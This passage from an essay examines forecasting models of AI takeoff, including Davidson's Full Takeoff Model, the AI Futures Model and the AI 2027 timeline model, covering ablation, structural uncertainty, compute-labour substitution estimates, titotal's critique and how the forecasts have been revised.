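Davidson's most informative experiment may be the one in which AI automates nothing, which he describes as roughly what would happen if people used AI only for demonstrations and never deployed it. In his best-guess scenario, takeoff takes about 12 years without automation, compared with five years with it. The AI Futures Model's website similarly has checkboxes that turn off some of the model's features.

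We can't simply attribute the missing seven years to automation, because a mechanism's effect depends on what else is running. In the previous section's worked example, automating 90% of coding raised the growth rate of algorithms from 1.7 to 3.6 times today's. If the company hadn't bought more chips, automation would only have raised it from 0.7 to 1.4 times. So automation adds nearly two years' worth of today's progress to each year with the extra chips, but only about 0.7 years' worth without them.

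The same caution applies when modellers explain why two versions of a model give different results. The AI Futures Project found that its new model, with median parameters, put the full automation of coding about five years later than its earlier *AI 2027* model. It attributes roughly two of those years to a smaller effect from early automation, and one to including the compute needed for experiments. These rough figures are useful, but when mechanisms interact, such a breakdown can depend on the order in which modellers make the changes.

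Ablation also can't show that a mechanism operates outside the program, so it wouldn't settle the two modellers' disagreement about banning AI from AI research.

### Finding a simpler formula

Davidson found that automation sped up his simulated takeoff by about 2.5 times, and noticed that a toy model gave strikingly similar results. In the toy model, crossing the gap means travelling from 1 to 0, and the speed is constant if AI automates nothing.

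A formula of this kind is easy to build. One example assumes that the share of tasks AI can do, f, rises evenly from 0.2 to 1 across the gap. If people concentrate on the remaining tasks, progress is 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as fast as without AI, so each part of the gap takes (1 − f) times as long. The average of 1 − f over the gap is 0.4, so a takeoff that would have lasted 12 years lasts 4.8.

This is almost exactly what the full simulation gives, but some of the agreement must be luck. The formula doesn't account for AI's ability to do far more work on the automated tasks than people did. With Davidson's preferred setting for bottlenecks, unlimited AI labour would multiply output by up to 1 ÷ (1 − f)³, and putting this into the formula cuts takeoff to about a year and a half. The formula also leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which lengthens takeoff. These omissions presumably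 cancel out at Davidson's best guesses, but they may not with other inputs.

A surrogate formula can match a simulation's headline result but respond differently when the settings change. To test for this, a modeller could choose new settings, record what the formula predicts, and then run the simulation to compare. If the results matched, people could use the formula to answer what-if questions about the simulation on paper, which is close to what Kuorikoski means by understanding it.

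Kwa's model is a different kind of simplification. He built it in about 15 hours from parts similar to the larger model's, rather than fitting it to that model's output, and he left out the time horizon. He also assumed that AI never fully automates research and that no task can substitute for another, both of which should delay progress. He still got a median of 2032 for 99% automation, not far from the larger model's dates for its own milestones. This is some evidence that an early date doesn't depend on the contested assumption about shrinking doublings. But nobody can use his model to find out how constant doublings would change the larger model's results.

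### Letting readers move the sliders

Epoch AI built a website where anyone can adjust the Full Takeoff Model's parameters and see how the graphs change. It hopes the site will help people develop their intuitions about AI. The AI Futures Model has a similar site.

The early user who summarised the sensitivity analysis found, with the help of sliders, the odd link between the time horizon and takeoff speed described in the last section. But the user was overwhelmed by the number of parameters, couldn't find all the equations in one place, and complained about having to trust whoever had estimated the values.

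Talking to two of the developers for about an hour seems to have helped more. The user then claimed "a decent understanding of the model" and posted a summary of its equations. One developer replied that the summary had left out the limits on how good research taste can get. Kuorikoski would presumably prefer the summary to adjusting the sliders, because other people could read it and check whether the user was right.

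### How the modellers treat their own output

Eli Lifland doesn't simply accept the AI Futures Model's output. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published the output with his parameters alongside his own view.

| Quantity | Model with Lifland's parameters | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder, median date | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Automated Coder, 90th percentile | 2062 | 2085 |
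| Superintelligence within one year of the Automated Coder | 26% | 30% |
| Superintelligence within three years of it | 43% | 60% |

He moved the dates later mainly because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes. He had done the same with its predecessor, moving the median from December 2028 to 2030, and the later date now looked better to him. He also thought a shortage of training data, which the model doesn't track separately, could slow progress a bit.

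Lifland adjusted his takeoff forecast in the other direction, towards a faster takeoff. The model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, and he thought even a year might be long enough for these to make a substantial difference. With vast amounts of AI labour, companies could also switch to research that needs less compute. He expected undiscovered mistakes to make takeoff slower on balance, but thought these omissions mattered more.

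Davidson raised the 90th percentile of his distribution. He also lowered the 10th percentile from 0.8 years to 0.3, mostly because AI progress might jump, which his equations don't allow.

Adjustments like these are sensible, but they make the forecasts harder to interpret. If Lifland's 60% turns out to be a good estimate, some of the credit will belong to his judgement, because the model gave 43%. Some of his reasons are also easier for other people to check than others. Someone could add chip production to the model and see whether it shortens takeoff as much as he thinks, but no one can test the effect of still-unknown mistakes this way.

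Daniel Kokotajlo mostly followed the model against his own intuition. He felt the Automated Coder couldn't be more than five years away, considering how much had happened in the previous five, but decided this feeling was probably wrong. He kept the model's median but widened its distribution, leaving, for example, a 6% chance of no human-level AI by 2050.

He had less confidence in the model's takeoff results. He considered it the best existing model of an intelligence explosion, but said that people understand the process very poorly and have paid it little attention. He shifted some probability towards faster takeoffs. He also questioned the model's pattern of an early Automated Coder usually leading to a fast takeoff. He reasoned that if the Automated Coder came late, companies would have accumulated so much compute that takeoff might be extremely fast.

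This last doubt is about how takeoff works, and better parameter values might not settle it. Kokotajlo expected that, for the time being, disputes over how to model takeoff would matter more than evidence about the parameters.

The developers give several reasons for modelling, some of which concern prediction. They want to be less unprepared, and they find it hard to combine so many considerations without numbers. Their best guess is that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone. They also want a forecast they can update when new data arrive.

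Their other reasons have more to do with understanding, though mostly of the forecasters. A reader can find out why the developers believe what they do, and the developers learn which arguments deserve more attention. All of this would be worthwhile even if the model were wrong about AI. Kokotajlo also values the model for representing the process in detail, and he argues about whether its mechanisms are right. But he doesn't claim that those details deserve much trust yet.

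### The case for trust without insight

People may not need to understand a simulation to trust it. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) defends this view, which it calls computational reliabilism. It starts from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, an unreliable espresso machine can make one good cup by luck, but if a reliable machine makes a good cup, the next one will probably be good too.

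Researchers may believe a simulation's results if the simulation usually gives trustworthy ones, even if nobody can follow the computation. Durán and Formanek add that researchers must be able to defend their reasons for calling the simulation reliable. They list four sources of reliability: verification and validation, robustness, a history of successful and unsuccessful use, and expert knowledge.

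Verification means checking that a program solves its equations correctly. Takeoff modellers can do this about as well as anyone, for example by shortening the time step or comparing a simple case with an exact solution, but it still takes work. The AI Futures Project found a bug in its *AI 2027* model. A developer of that model's successor says its graphs of very fast takeoffs look a bit like a series of straight lines, because the program gives up detail to run faster.

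Validation means comparing a model's results with the world, and takeoff models have had very little of it. Kwa wanted to test his model on data from before 2026, but thought this was probably impossible because the main effect in the model is AI automating AI research, which hardly happened before 2025. Researchers can measure how fast algorithms improve, but this only tests an input to the models.

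A result is robust only if several different models produce it. Durán and Formanek, following the philosopher Michael Weisberg, require the models to differ in structure, so ten thousand runs with different parameter values don't count. Their example is a pair of simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other treated populations as uniform groups linked by travel. The epidemic peaked at nearly the same time in both. In the second, 5% to 10% more people caught flu, which the researchers could attribute to its cruder assumptions about contacts.

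Takeoff modellers can compare the dates that different methods give. Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model differ in structure, but both give dates in the early 2030s. A much cruder method, which extends the growth in AI companies' revenue until it reaches 100 trillion dollars a year, gives a date around the end of 2031. But Kwa took some of his values from other people's models, and both his model and the AI Futures Model use Jones's equation for research. If research gets harder in some way that the equation doesn't capture, both models will be wrong for the same reason. There are even fewer models to compare for the time between the Automated Coder and superintelligence.

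The Event Horizon Telescope collects such sparse data that many very different images fit it, so astronomers must build extra assumptions into the programs that produce the pictures. Doboszewski and Elder (2026, *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*) think astronomers could also rely on machine learning programs that nobody can explain, but only where other methods provide independent checks. Takeoff modellers also have sparse data and need strong assumptions, but they have far fewer independent checks.

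A history of use helps only if the earlier uses were similar enough to the new one. Economists have used Jones's equation since the 1990s, and the formulas for combining labour with compute are also standard in economics. But Durán and Formanek warn that a method with a good record in one field can be unreliable in a completely different one. The takeoff models are only a few years old, and their record covers at most the approach to takeoff.

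The remaining source is expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek call rather weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic. They treat climate science as something of an exception, since data are scarce there and scientists must rely more on expert knowledge. The case for a similar exception is weaker for takeoff models, because climate scientists can draw on well-tested physics, while nobody is an expert on research that AI does alone.

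Takeoff models often rely on judgements that have very little evidence behind them. One check on the AI Futures Model's assumptions about research taste came from a survey with 12 responses. In another, Kokotajlo looked at the simulation's results for May 2030, when automation had made coding about ten times as productive. AI's research taste then equalled that of the median researcher at an AI company, and he wrote, "Sounds about right to me." Such a check can catch an absurd result, but Kokotajlo had also chosen the parameters, and he was comparing the result with his intuition about a situation that nobody has seen.

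These four grounds give us a decent case for trusting the programs to solve their equations, a modest case for taking their predicted dates seriously, and hardly any case for relying on their predicted takeoff speeds. Kokotajlo reached the same ranking without using the philosophical arguments.

### Why it helps to publish a guess

The complaint that a slider teaches people about the program, and not about AI, applies to all of these techniques.

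The developers answer that they would have to make these guesses anyway. Someone who says that superintelligence will probably follow quickly has also assumed something about research taste and compute, but nobody can see what. If the assumption is a number on a website, other people can dispute it.

When the early user objected to the 125-year horizon for an Automated Coder, one of the developers agreed and said this was partly why he had set his own value lower. Kwa objected to using the time horizon at all and suggested measuring how much AI speeds up researchers. Kokotajlo had also written in December that he would rather extrapolate coding uplift if there were enough data, and by August the project had added that method. People probably couldn't have argued so specifically about a forecast that consisted only of a date.

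Most of these disputes have ended with one guess replacing another, though, because the evidence that could settle them doesn't exist yet. Sliders also limit what people can dispute. A reader who thinks the required horizon is too long can change it, but one who thinks research taste isn't a separate skill from coding has to build another model, as Kwa did, because there is no slider for that.

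## Why models that fit the same data disagree about takeoff

Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about a model's equations, as opposed to its parameters. Adjusting a model's sliders doesn't account for it, and neither do Monte Carlo runs.

The line between the two kinds isn't sharp. In the equation "rate of change of A equals k times A to the power p", a modeller could draw p at random like any other parameter. But someone who assumes exponential growth has set p to 1, perhaps without noticing the choice.

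### Three models and one year of data

Suppose three modellers agree that algorithmic efficiency, A, is growing today at a rate of ln 3 a year, which would triple it in a year if the rate stayed constant. They all hold staff and chips fixed and disagree only about p. The table shows the factor by which A grows in each year.

| Period | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
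| Year 2 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Year 3 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 12 |
| Year 4 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 177 |
| All four years | 23 | 81 | 38,000 |

After one year, telling the first two models apart would require measuring progress to within about 10%. After four years, A is more than a thousand times larger in the third model than in the first, and the third model's A reaches infinity about half a year later.

Nobody can measure algorithmic progress to within 10%. Cunningham and colleagues list the published estimates. Anson Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that better pretraining methods raised efficiency threefold a year, while Gundlach and colleagues estimate from 1.5-fold a year in small training runs to 2.5-fold in the largest. For the whole process of building a model, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate 3.5-fold a year, and Ho estimated tenfold in 2026. These last two estimates differ by a factor of almost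 three, but after a year the models with p = 0.8 and p = 1.2 differ by a factor of only 1.3.

By the third year, even a rough measurement would tell the models apart, but if p is 1.2, two thirds of the time before the singularity will already have passed.

The three models' estimates of past growth differ just as much, but past data can't easily show which model is right. Over the four years before today, A would have grown 38,000-fold if p is 0.8, because a process that is slowing down must have been faster before, and only 23-fold if p is 1.2. The models hold staff and chips fixed, but AI companies were adding both very quickly in those years. Correcting for that would require knowing how much progress the extra staff and chips produced, which is part of what the modellers disagree about.

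### Estimates that already contain a model

Another problem with the estimates is that researchers usually can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly. Instead, they estimate how much of the improvement in AI capability came from extra training compute and attribute the rest to better algorithms. To do this, they need an equation for how algorithms and compute combine. The usual one sets capability equal to A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute.

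Cunningham and colleagues compare this with an extreme alternative, in which capability is T multiplied by whichever is smaller, A or T. A better algorithm then helps only a company with enough compute to take advantage of it. Suppose A is 100 and T is 1,000, in made-up units. Both equations give a capability of 100,000, and their results match as long as A doesn't exceed T. Now suppose the company stops adding compute and AI raises A to 10,000. Capability rises to ten million under the first equation but only to one million under the second, where further improvements to the algorithms have no effect without more compute.

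In a takeoff driven by software alone, A grows and T doesn't, so the two equations could match across the whole history of AI but give different predictions for takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues think Gundlach's team has shown conclusively that the first equation is wrong, because algorithms have improved much more for large training runs than for small ones. But this doesn't prove that progress would stall without more compute. Companies have been increasing their compute for years, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that work well at large scale. If they, or their AI systems, had only a fixed amount of compute, they might find algorithms that make better use of it.

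### What a finite stretch of data can show

Ord argues more generally that, unless we assume something about the form of the equation, no finite set of measurements can confirm or rule out singular growth. Whether growth is singular depends on the total time A spends on all the steps to infinity. Any data we collect cover only the first few steps, and faster growth later can make up for slow growth in those steps.

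For example, suppose A triples every year until it reaches a million, and p then changes from 1 to 2. A laboratory could observe twelve years of steady exponential growth, and A would still reach infinity within a year of passing a million. Conversely, if p is 1.2 until A reaches a thousand and 1 after that, growth looks for more than three years as if it will reach infinity in finite time, but it never does.

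Rising growth rates don't settle whether there will be a singularity either, as the A × log A example showed. In another of Ord's examples, an intelligence measure grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. A modeller who assumes that growth follows a power of A will predict a singularity, but if the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points each month, the measure never reaches infinity.

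Ord still thinks measurements have some value. If a 1% rise in A makes progress more than 1% faster, he counts that as limited evidence for an explosion, but he would also want to know how the size of this effect is changing and how far generation times can fall. Forecasting the next five years is slightly easier than his theorem suggests, because the equation has to hold only for the range of A expected by then. The three-model example shows that finding such an equation can still be hard.

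### Whether researchers can replace compute

How far research labour can replace experimental compute matters more than most structural questions for a takeoff driven by software. Very good researchers might need fewer experiments because they design them more carefully, or they might still have to test every idea at full scale.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. This elasticity is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Economists call two inputs substitutes if the figure is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

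Whether the model predicts an explosion depends on whether the figure is above or below 1. Suppose AI can do everything a human researcher does, and the company adds no chips. If the figure is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and research effort can keep growing with the supply of AI labour. Growth is then singular if λ is greater than β, as in the small models earlier. If the figure is below 1, they are complements, and the fixed supply of compute caps research effort. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, partly because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without help from AI.

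The analysis uses 27 observations, each for one company in one year. It compares research compute per employee with the average wage divided by the cost of renting compute. The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 2.58, which makes them good substitutes.

They then tried a second version, in which the company combines labour with the number of near-frontier experiments it can run. That number depends on research compute divided by training compute, since realistic experiments must get bigger as the largest AI models do, and the same amount of compute then allows fewer of them. The estimated elasticity was now −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

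The answer reverses because the two versions use different prices. Over the decade, the companies shifted their spending from wages towards compute. The first version uses the price of a unit of compute, which fell far relative to wages, so the shift implies that companies could replace labour with compute. The second uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose relative to wages. Companies were then spending a larger share on the input that was getting more expensive, which implies that they couldn't manage without it.

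Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two. They say the first uses better data, but if it were correct, accounting for training compute shouldn't have changed the result.

Both estimates are weaker than they look, because the companies don't publish their research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, so it is hard to see how anyone could use the data to learn how companies trade off experiments against people. They acknowledge that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong.

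Whitfill and Wu's first estimate is sensitive to how they calculate the price of compute. When they changed the method, the elasticity fell from above 1 to 0.89. They nevertheless describe all their checks as giving qualitatively similar results. Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

Even a reliable estimate of the elasticity below 1 would leave it unclear how fast takeoff could be. If compute and labour matter equally at the start, unlimited labour would double research effort at an elasticity of 0.5 and multiply it by roughly 300 at 0.89. In this model, both values rule out singular growth unless ideas get easier to find, but 0.89 would still allow an extremely fast takeoff.

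### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

The same problem arose in a widely read forecast. In 2025, before the AI Futures Model, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. With the scenario, it published a model of when the first "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply.

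The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal read both the write-up and the roughly 300 lines of code and wrote a long critique, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*.

One of the model's two methods extended METR's time horizon, in this case at an 80% success rate. The main forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, each gave a probability of about 40% to a curve on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The write-up described this curve in words, and titotal worked out the equation. With a starting horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months, it is approximately:

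horizon after t months = 15 minutes ÷ (1 − t/45)^6.6

This has the same form as the singular curves in the three-model example, with p at about 1.15. As with the shrinking doublings in the AI Futures Model, the horizon becomes infinite at a fixed time. Here that takes 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. When a Reddit user started the model at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the median date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in 2026. On the accelerating curve alone, this change delays a horizon of ten working years by about eight months, compared with more than 13 years if every doubling took 4.5 months.

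Nobody intended the model for AI that can only do 15-nanosecond tasks, and a formula can be useful near its starting point and absurd far away from it. But the test still shows that the equation leaves out the main reason for believing it. The forecasters thought that someone who can do a one-month task needs few new skills for a two-month task, whereas going from one day to two is harder. That reasoning is about long tasks, but the equation makes each doubling take less time than the last from the start, however short the tasks are.

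Lifland had already begun to change this. In an updated version, the acceleration could start later, at a randomly drawn horizon. titotal saw no justification for the delay. Lifland answered that the argument is much stronger for long tasks, since going from 100 years to 1,000 is probably much easier than going from one day to ten. He wasn't sure, though, that he had modelled the delay correctly.

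### Other curves through the same points

To find out how tightly METR's 11 data points constrain the curve's shape, titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers. In the first, each doubling took about 8% less time than the last. The second also grew faster than an exponential but never reached infinity. They fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 the first gives an infinite time horizon and the second gives one of a few months.

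titotal also drew six curves to represent six stories about AI progress, and worked out when each would reach the horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland required for a superhuman coder.

| Story | Reaches Jurkovic's 1.5 months | Reaches Lifland's 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* curve with Jurkovic's median values | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
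| The faster pace of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up without a singularity | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

titotal doesn't endorse any of these stories or consider them equally likely. Some of them fit only if we accept an argument for ignoring the earliest data points, so the pair of fitted curves is better evidence of structural uncertainty. In that pair, both curves use all the data, and nobody has to explain anything away.

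### Where the write-up and the code differed

Some of the other problems were unrelated to the shape of the curve. The forecasters preferred their second method, which began by predicting when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks. In their write-up, they fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores and got a date between early 2026 and early 2027, with 80% confidence. But titotal found that the code instead used a range of dates typed in by each forecaster. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal at first accused the forecasters of leaving these dates out of the write-up, then found them in a table and apologised, but maintained that readers would still get the wrong impression.

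The project had also shared a graph of the accelerating curve, which Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, called "AI 2027's prediction". The model hadn't produced the graph. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%.

A less visible problem was in the equation for how much AI speeds up research. Jurkovic thought that AI had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster, so the forecasters set the present speed to about 1.1 times the speed without AI. titotal ran the equation backwards and found that it put the speed in 2022 at about 0.6, which would mean that progress had become about 66% faster since then. To get 1 in 2022 and 1.1 today from the same equation, the forecasters would have had to set the speed when the superhuman coder arrives to only 1.17.

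### What the forecasters conceded

Lifland replied for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, and they awarded titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that the graph didn't represent the model and that the write-up should have explained how they adjusted the RE-Bench dates. They thought it plausible that RE-Bench shouldn't be in the model at all. They also stopped using the fact that companies now release models sooner after training them as an argument for the accelerating curve, since titotal had pointed out that this would make recent progress look faster than it was.

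They hadn't had time to look closely at the equation for research speedups, though the size of the speedup seemed reasonable to them.

They conceded very little about the shape of the curve. Lifland admitted that the choice of formula was fairly arbitrary, but he found titotal's alternative less plausible. He said that even without built-in acceleration, the model gave a superhuman coder more than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. He and Kokotajlo also rejected the demand for more validation. They too would have liked more data, but thought they could get it only by leaving out factors that obviously matter, and they considered a flawed model better than none. They replied that the critique wouldn't move their median date much, though Lifland later added that the corrections might.

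### Opacity or link uncertainty

The phantom RE-Bench fit, the mislabelled graph and the odd speed for 2022 were all failures to see what the program did. This opacity was mild and curable, since one physicist could follow the program in their spare time. But the write-up contained almost no equations, so most readers could not tell what they were looking at. The forecasters missed things too, choosing the present speed without noticing what it implied about the past.

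There is link uncertainty about whether each doubling really takes less time than the last. Anyone can now read the formula, but the people who understand it best still disagree about whether AI progress follows it. The two fitted curves show that METR's 11 data points can't settle the question. Perfect documentation would have prevented the first group of faults, but not this uncertainty. The reply from Lifland and Kokotajlo supports this, because they conceded most of the points about what the program did but few about how AI progress works.

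The nanosecond test belongs to both groups. Writing the formula down made it easy to see that the starting horizon hardly mattered, and people could then ask whether the formula matched the forecasters' reason for using it.

### Experiments that would separate the models

Experiments could help resolve the disagreement about compute and labour. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and labour and compare their progress. That would be expensive, so they also suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

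The size of the change matters a great deal. The table shows how much research effort would rise with extra labour at three elasticities, if compute stays fixed and the two inputs matter equally at the start. The middle elasticity is close to the AI Futures Model's median setting for coding labour.

| Elasticity of substitution | Twice the labour | Thirty times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | No change |
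| 0.87 | 1.4 times | 4.4 times |
| 2.58 | 1.5 times | 11.7 times |

Doubling a team would show whether extra labour is useless without extra experiments, but it would not reliably distinguish 0.87 from 2.58, even though these values are on opposite sides of 1. A thirtyfold increase in labour would distinguish them, and a company could arrange one far more easily with AI than with people. The managers' survey only covers doublings, so it can't reliably distinguish them either.

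Companies could test which of the two equations for capability is right by training models with old and new algorithms at several sizes and comparing how much the new algorithms help at each size. To find out whether researchers would adapt to a shortage of compute, they could ask a team to improve algorithms for small training runs only, and measure its progress.

The assumption that time horizons accelerate needs a different sort of evidence. The forecasters guessed that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week, and titotal wanted this measured. One could record how much additional training AI needs for each doubling of task length. If the amount falls steadily as tasks get longer, the accelerating curve has some support, and if it stays the same, the main argument for the curve is wrong.

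METR has tried to measure what AI research labour achieves as companies buy more of it. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup, and their returns fell much more slowly. This suggests that buying more AI labour doesn't yet strengthen the feedback loop much, though the agents' results come from a single run on one task. METR could repeat the test with each new generation of AI to find out whether the point where progress levels off is moving, and how fast.

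The most direct way to estimate p would be to hold one research group's staff and compute fixed for a few years, let it use better AI as it becomes available, and measure its progress every year by the same method. Using one method matters because differences in measurement could explain much of the gap between 3.5-fold and tenfold. Even a method that always overestimates progress can detect a change in growth. In the three-model example, yearly growth falls from 2.7 to 2.3 times, stays at 3, or rises from 3.5 to 5.2, so two years of consistent measurements might be enough to tell the models apart. By Ord's argument, the result would hold only for the range of A the group had covered, so the company would have to continue the experiment as its AI improved.

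## How the forecasts have changed and how they have fared

Experiments like these would take years. Until they are done, the main evidence about how well takeoff models predict comes from the dates modellers have published for AI milestones. None of these milestones has been reached, but people can check why the modellers changed their dates and whether AI has so far progressed as they expected.

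The table lists the main forecasts. The superhuman coder is a somewhat more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, so dates for different milestones aren't directly comparable.

| Date and model | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, Full Takeoff Model | Full automation of cognitive tasks around 2040 | First version |
| 2025, same model, newer inputs | Full automation in the late 2020s or early 2030s | New data, and a new judgement about existing AI |
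| April 2025, *AI 2027* model | Superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028, depending on the method | First version |
| December 2025, AI Futures Model | Superhuman coder around the end of 2031 | Mostly new equations |
| April 2026, same model | Automated Coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, before: late 2029) or mid-2030 (Lifland, before: early 2032) | New data, and for Kokotajlo a lower requirement |
| August 2026, same model | Slightly earlier than in April | New equations, new data and a new condition |

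### One bad input

The 2040 date comes from a single run with Davidson's best guesses. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 2045 as the median of the Monte Carlo runs, so even the original forecast depends on whether one uses the single run or the median.

In 2025, John Crox updated the model with Epoch AI's measurements of recent progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses his work to explain what went wrong with both Davidson's forecast and its predecessor, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report. Davidson and Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Cotra came close on spending and the price of computing. Her big mistake was expecting algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, when they improved by about 200%.

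She had based that estimate mainly on one study of six image-recognition systems, then adjusted it towards slower progress. She admitted spending less time on it than on any other major part of the model. Later research found that algorithms improve far more slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simple gains, than on hard ones.

A wrong growth rate can put a forecast off by a decade even if every equation in the model is right. Suppose human-level AI needs a trillion times the effective compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. By rough arithmetic, AI companies would get there in about 2042 if effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, and in about 2032 if it grew 10.7-fold. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now favour, partly because it used fixed values for some of its most important inputs.

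Only part of the revision came from measurements. Using Epoch AI's growth rates alone moved the date of full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also judged that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research, which implied that full automation needed about 2 × 10^32 operations rather than 10^36. With both changes, his central run reached full automation in late 2028.

### Five years from better equations

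By contrast, the AI 2027 forecast moved later. With Lifland's median parameters and an accelerating time horizon, the original model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, while its successor predicted one in December 2031.

Three of those five years came from the new treatment of early automation and experiments. According to the AI Futures Project, slower projected growth in chips and staff added about one year, and new parameter values added another. AI's time horizon at an 80% success rate had also grown more slowly than the forecasters expected, but that accounted for only 0.6 years.

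The developers found that they had unintentionally assumed in their old equations that better algorithms never get harder to find. Under those equations, if AI doubled the speed of research, efficiency would grow twice as fast forever, which happens in Jones's equation only if β is zero. The old model also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help before it could do all the coding.

The new date came mostly from what the developers had learned about their model, so it was only weak evidence that AI had slowed down.

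Newspapers made the change look larger than it was. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's timeline resembled Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time they published it, Kokotajlo's median for AGI (here, AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks) was 2028, although 2027 was still his most likely year. The most likely year often comes before the median when a distribution has a long tail of late dates. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) complains that several newspapers compared the old most likely year with a new median, and that some attributed results from Lifland's parameters to Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030.

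His earlier revisions were much larger. His median was roughly 2070 in 2018, about 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021, 2031 in April 2025 and 2035 by that November. A revision of a year or two is small compared with these changes and with the decades between Lifland's 10th and 90th percentiles.

### A lower requirement and a new condition

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts for the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo (2026) gives four reasons, three of which concern data. METR had released a new version of its time-horizon tests, and newer AI systems had kept to the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo also estimated the present doubling time at 4 months and Lifland at 4.5, down from the 5.5 both had used before.

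The other reason was that Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he required of an Automated Coder from three years of work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The simplified calculation from earlier, which starts from a horizon of half an hour, gives a rough estimate of each change's effect. If every doubling takes the same time, the faster doublings bring the Automated Coder forward by about 20 months and the lower requirement brings it forward by another six. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the faster doublings bring it forward by about 11 months and the lower requirement by another two.

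The milestone stayed the same, but Kokotajlo changed his mind about which test result corresponds to it. He risked counting Opus 4.6 twice, once as a point on the trend and once as a reason to change the test result the trend had to reach. Using Opus 4.6 for both was fair if it was more useful than expected from its time horizon.

Kokotajlo had partly predicted this revision in December, when he wrote that he had private information favouring earlier dates and expected his next update to move in that direction. A forecaster who expects to revise in a particular direction should usually do so immediately, so his December median was probably later than his evidence justified.

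The August update changed what the forecasts mean. The AI Futures Project had implied that its forecasts allowed for governments and others slowing AI down, although some of the forecasters had assumed no such slowdown. It now forecasts what will happen if AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. This makes the forecasts clearer but harder to score. If the Automated Coder arrives late after a government has restricted AI research, people will need a model to estimate when it would otherwise have arrived.

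Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods for dating the Automated Coder, based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue, gave nearly the same answer, and this made him slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence, but the same people chose the parameters for all three methods, and the project concedes that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Lifland had seen the results of a simpler uplift calculation before he chose his uplift parameters. All three methods also rely on the same projections of computing power and research. Brendan Halstead, by contrast, lowered his model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, because the model's forecast seemed overconfident.

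### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* made many predictions for specific dates, and its authors have since graded those for 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates how fast each predicted quantity moved compared with the scenario. It estimates that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted.

| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
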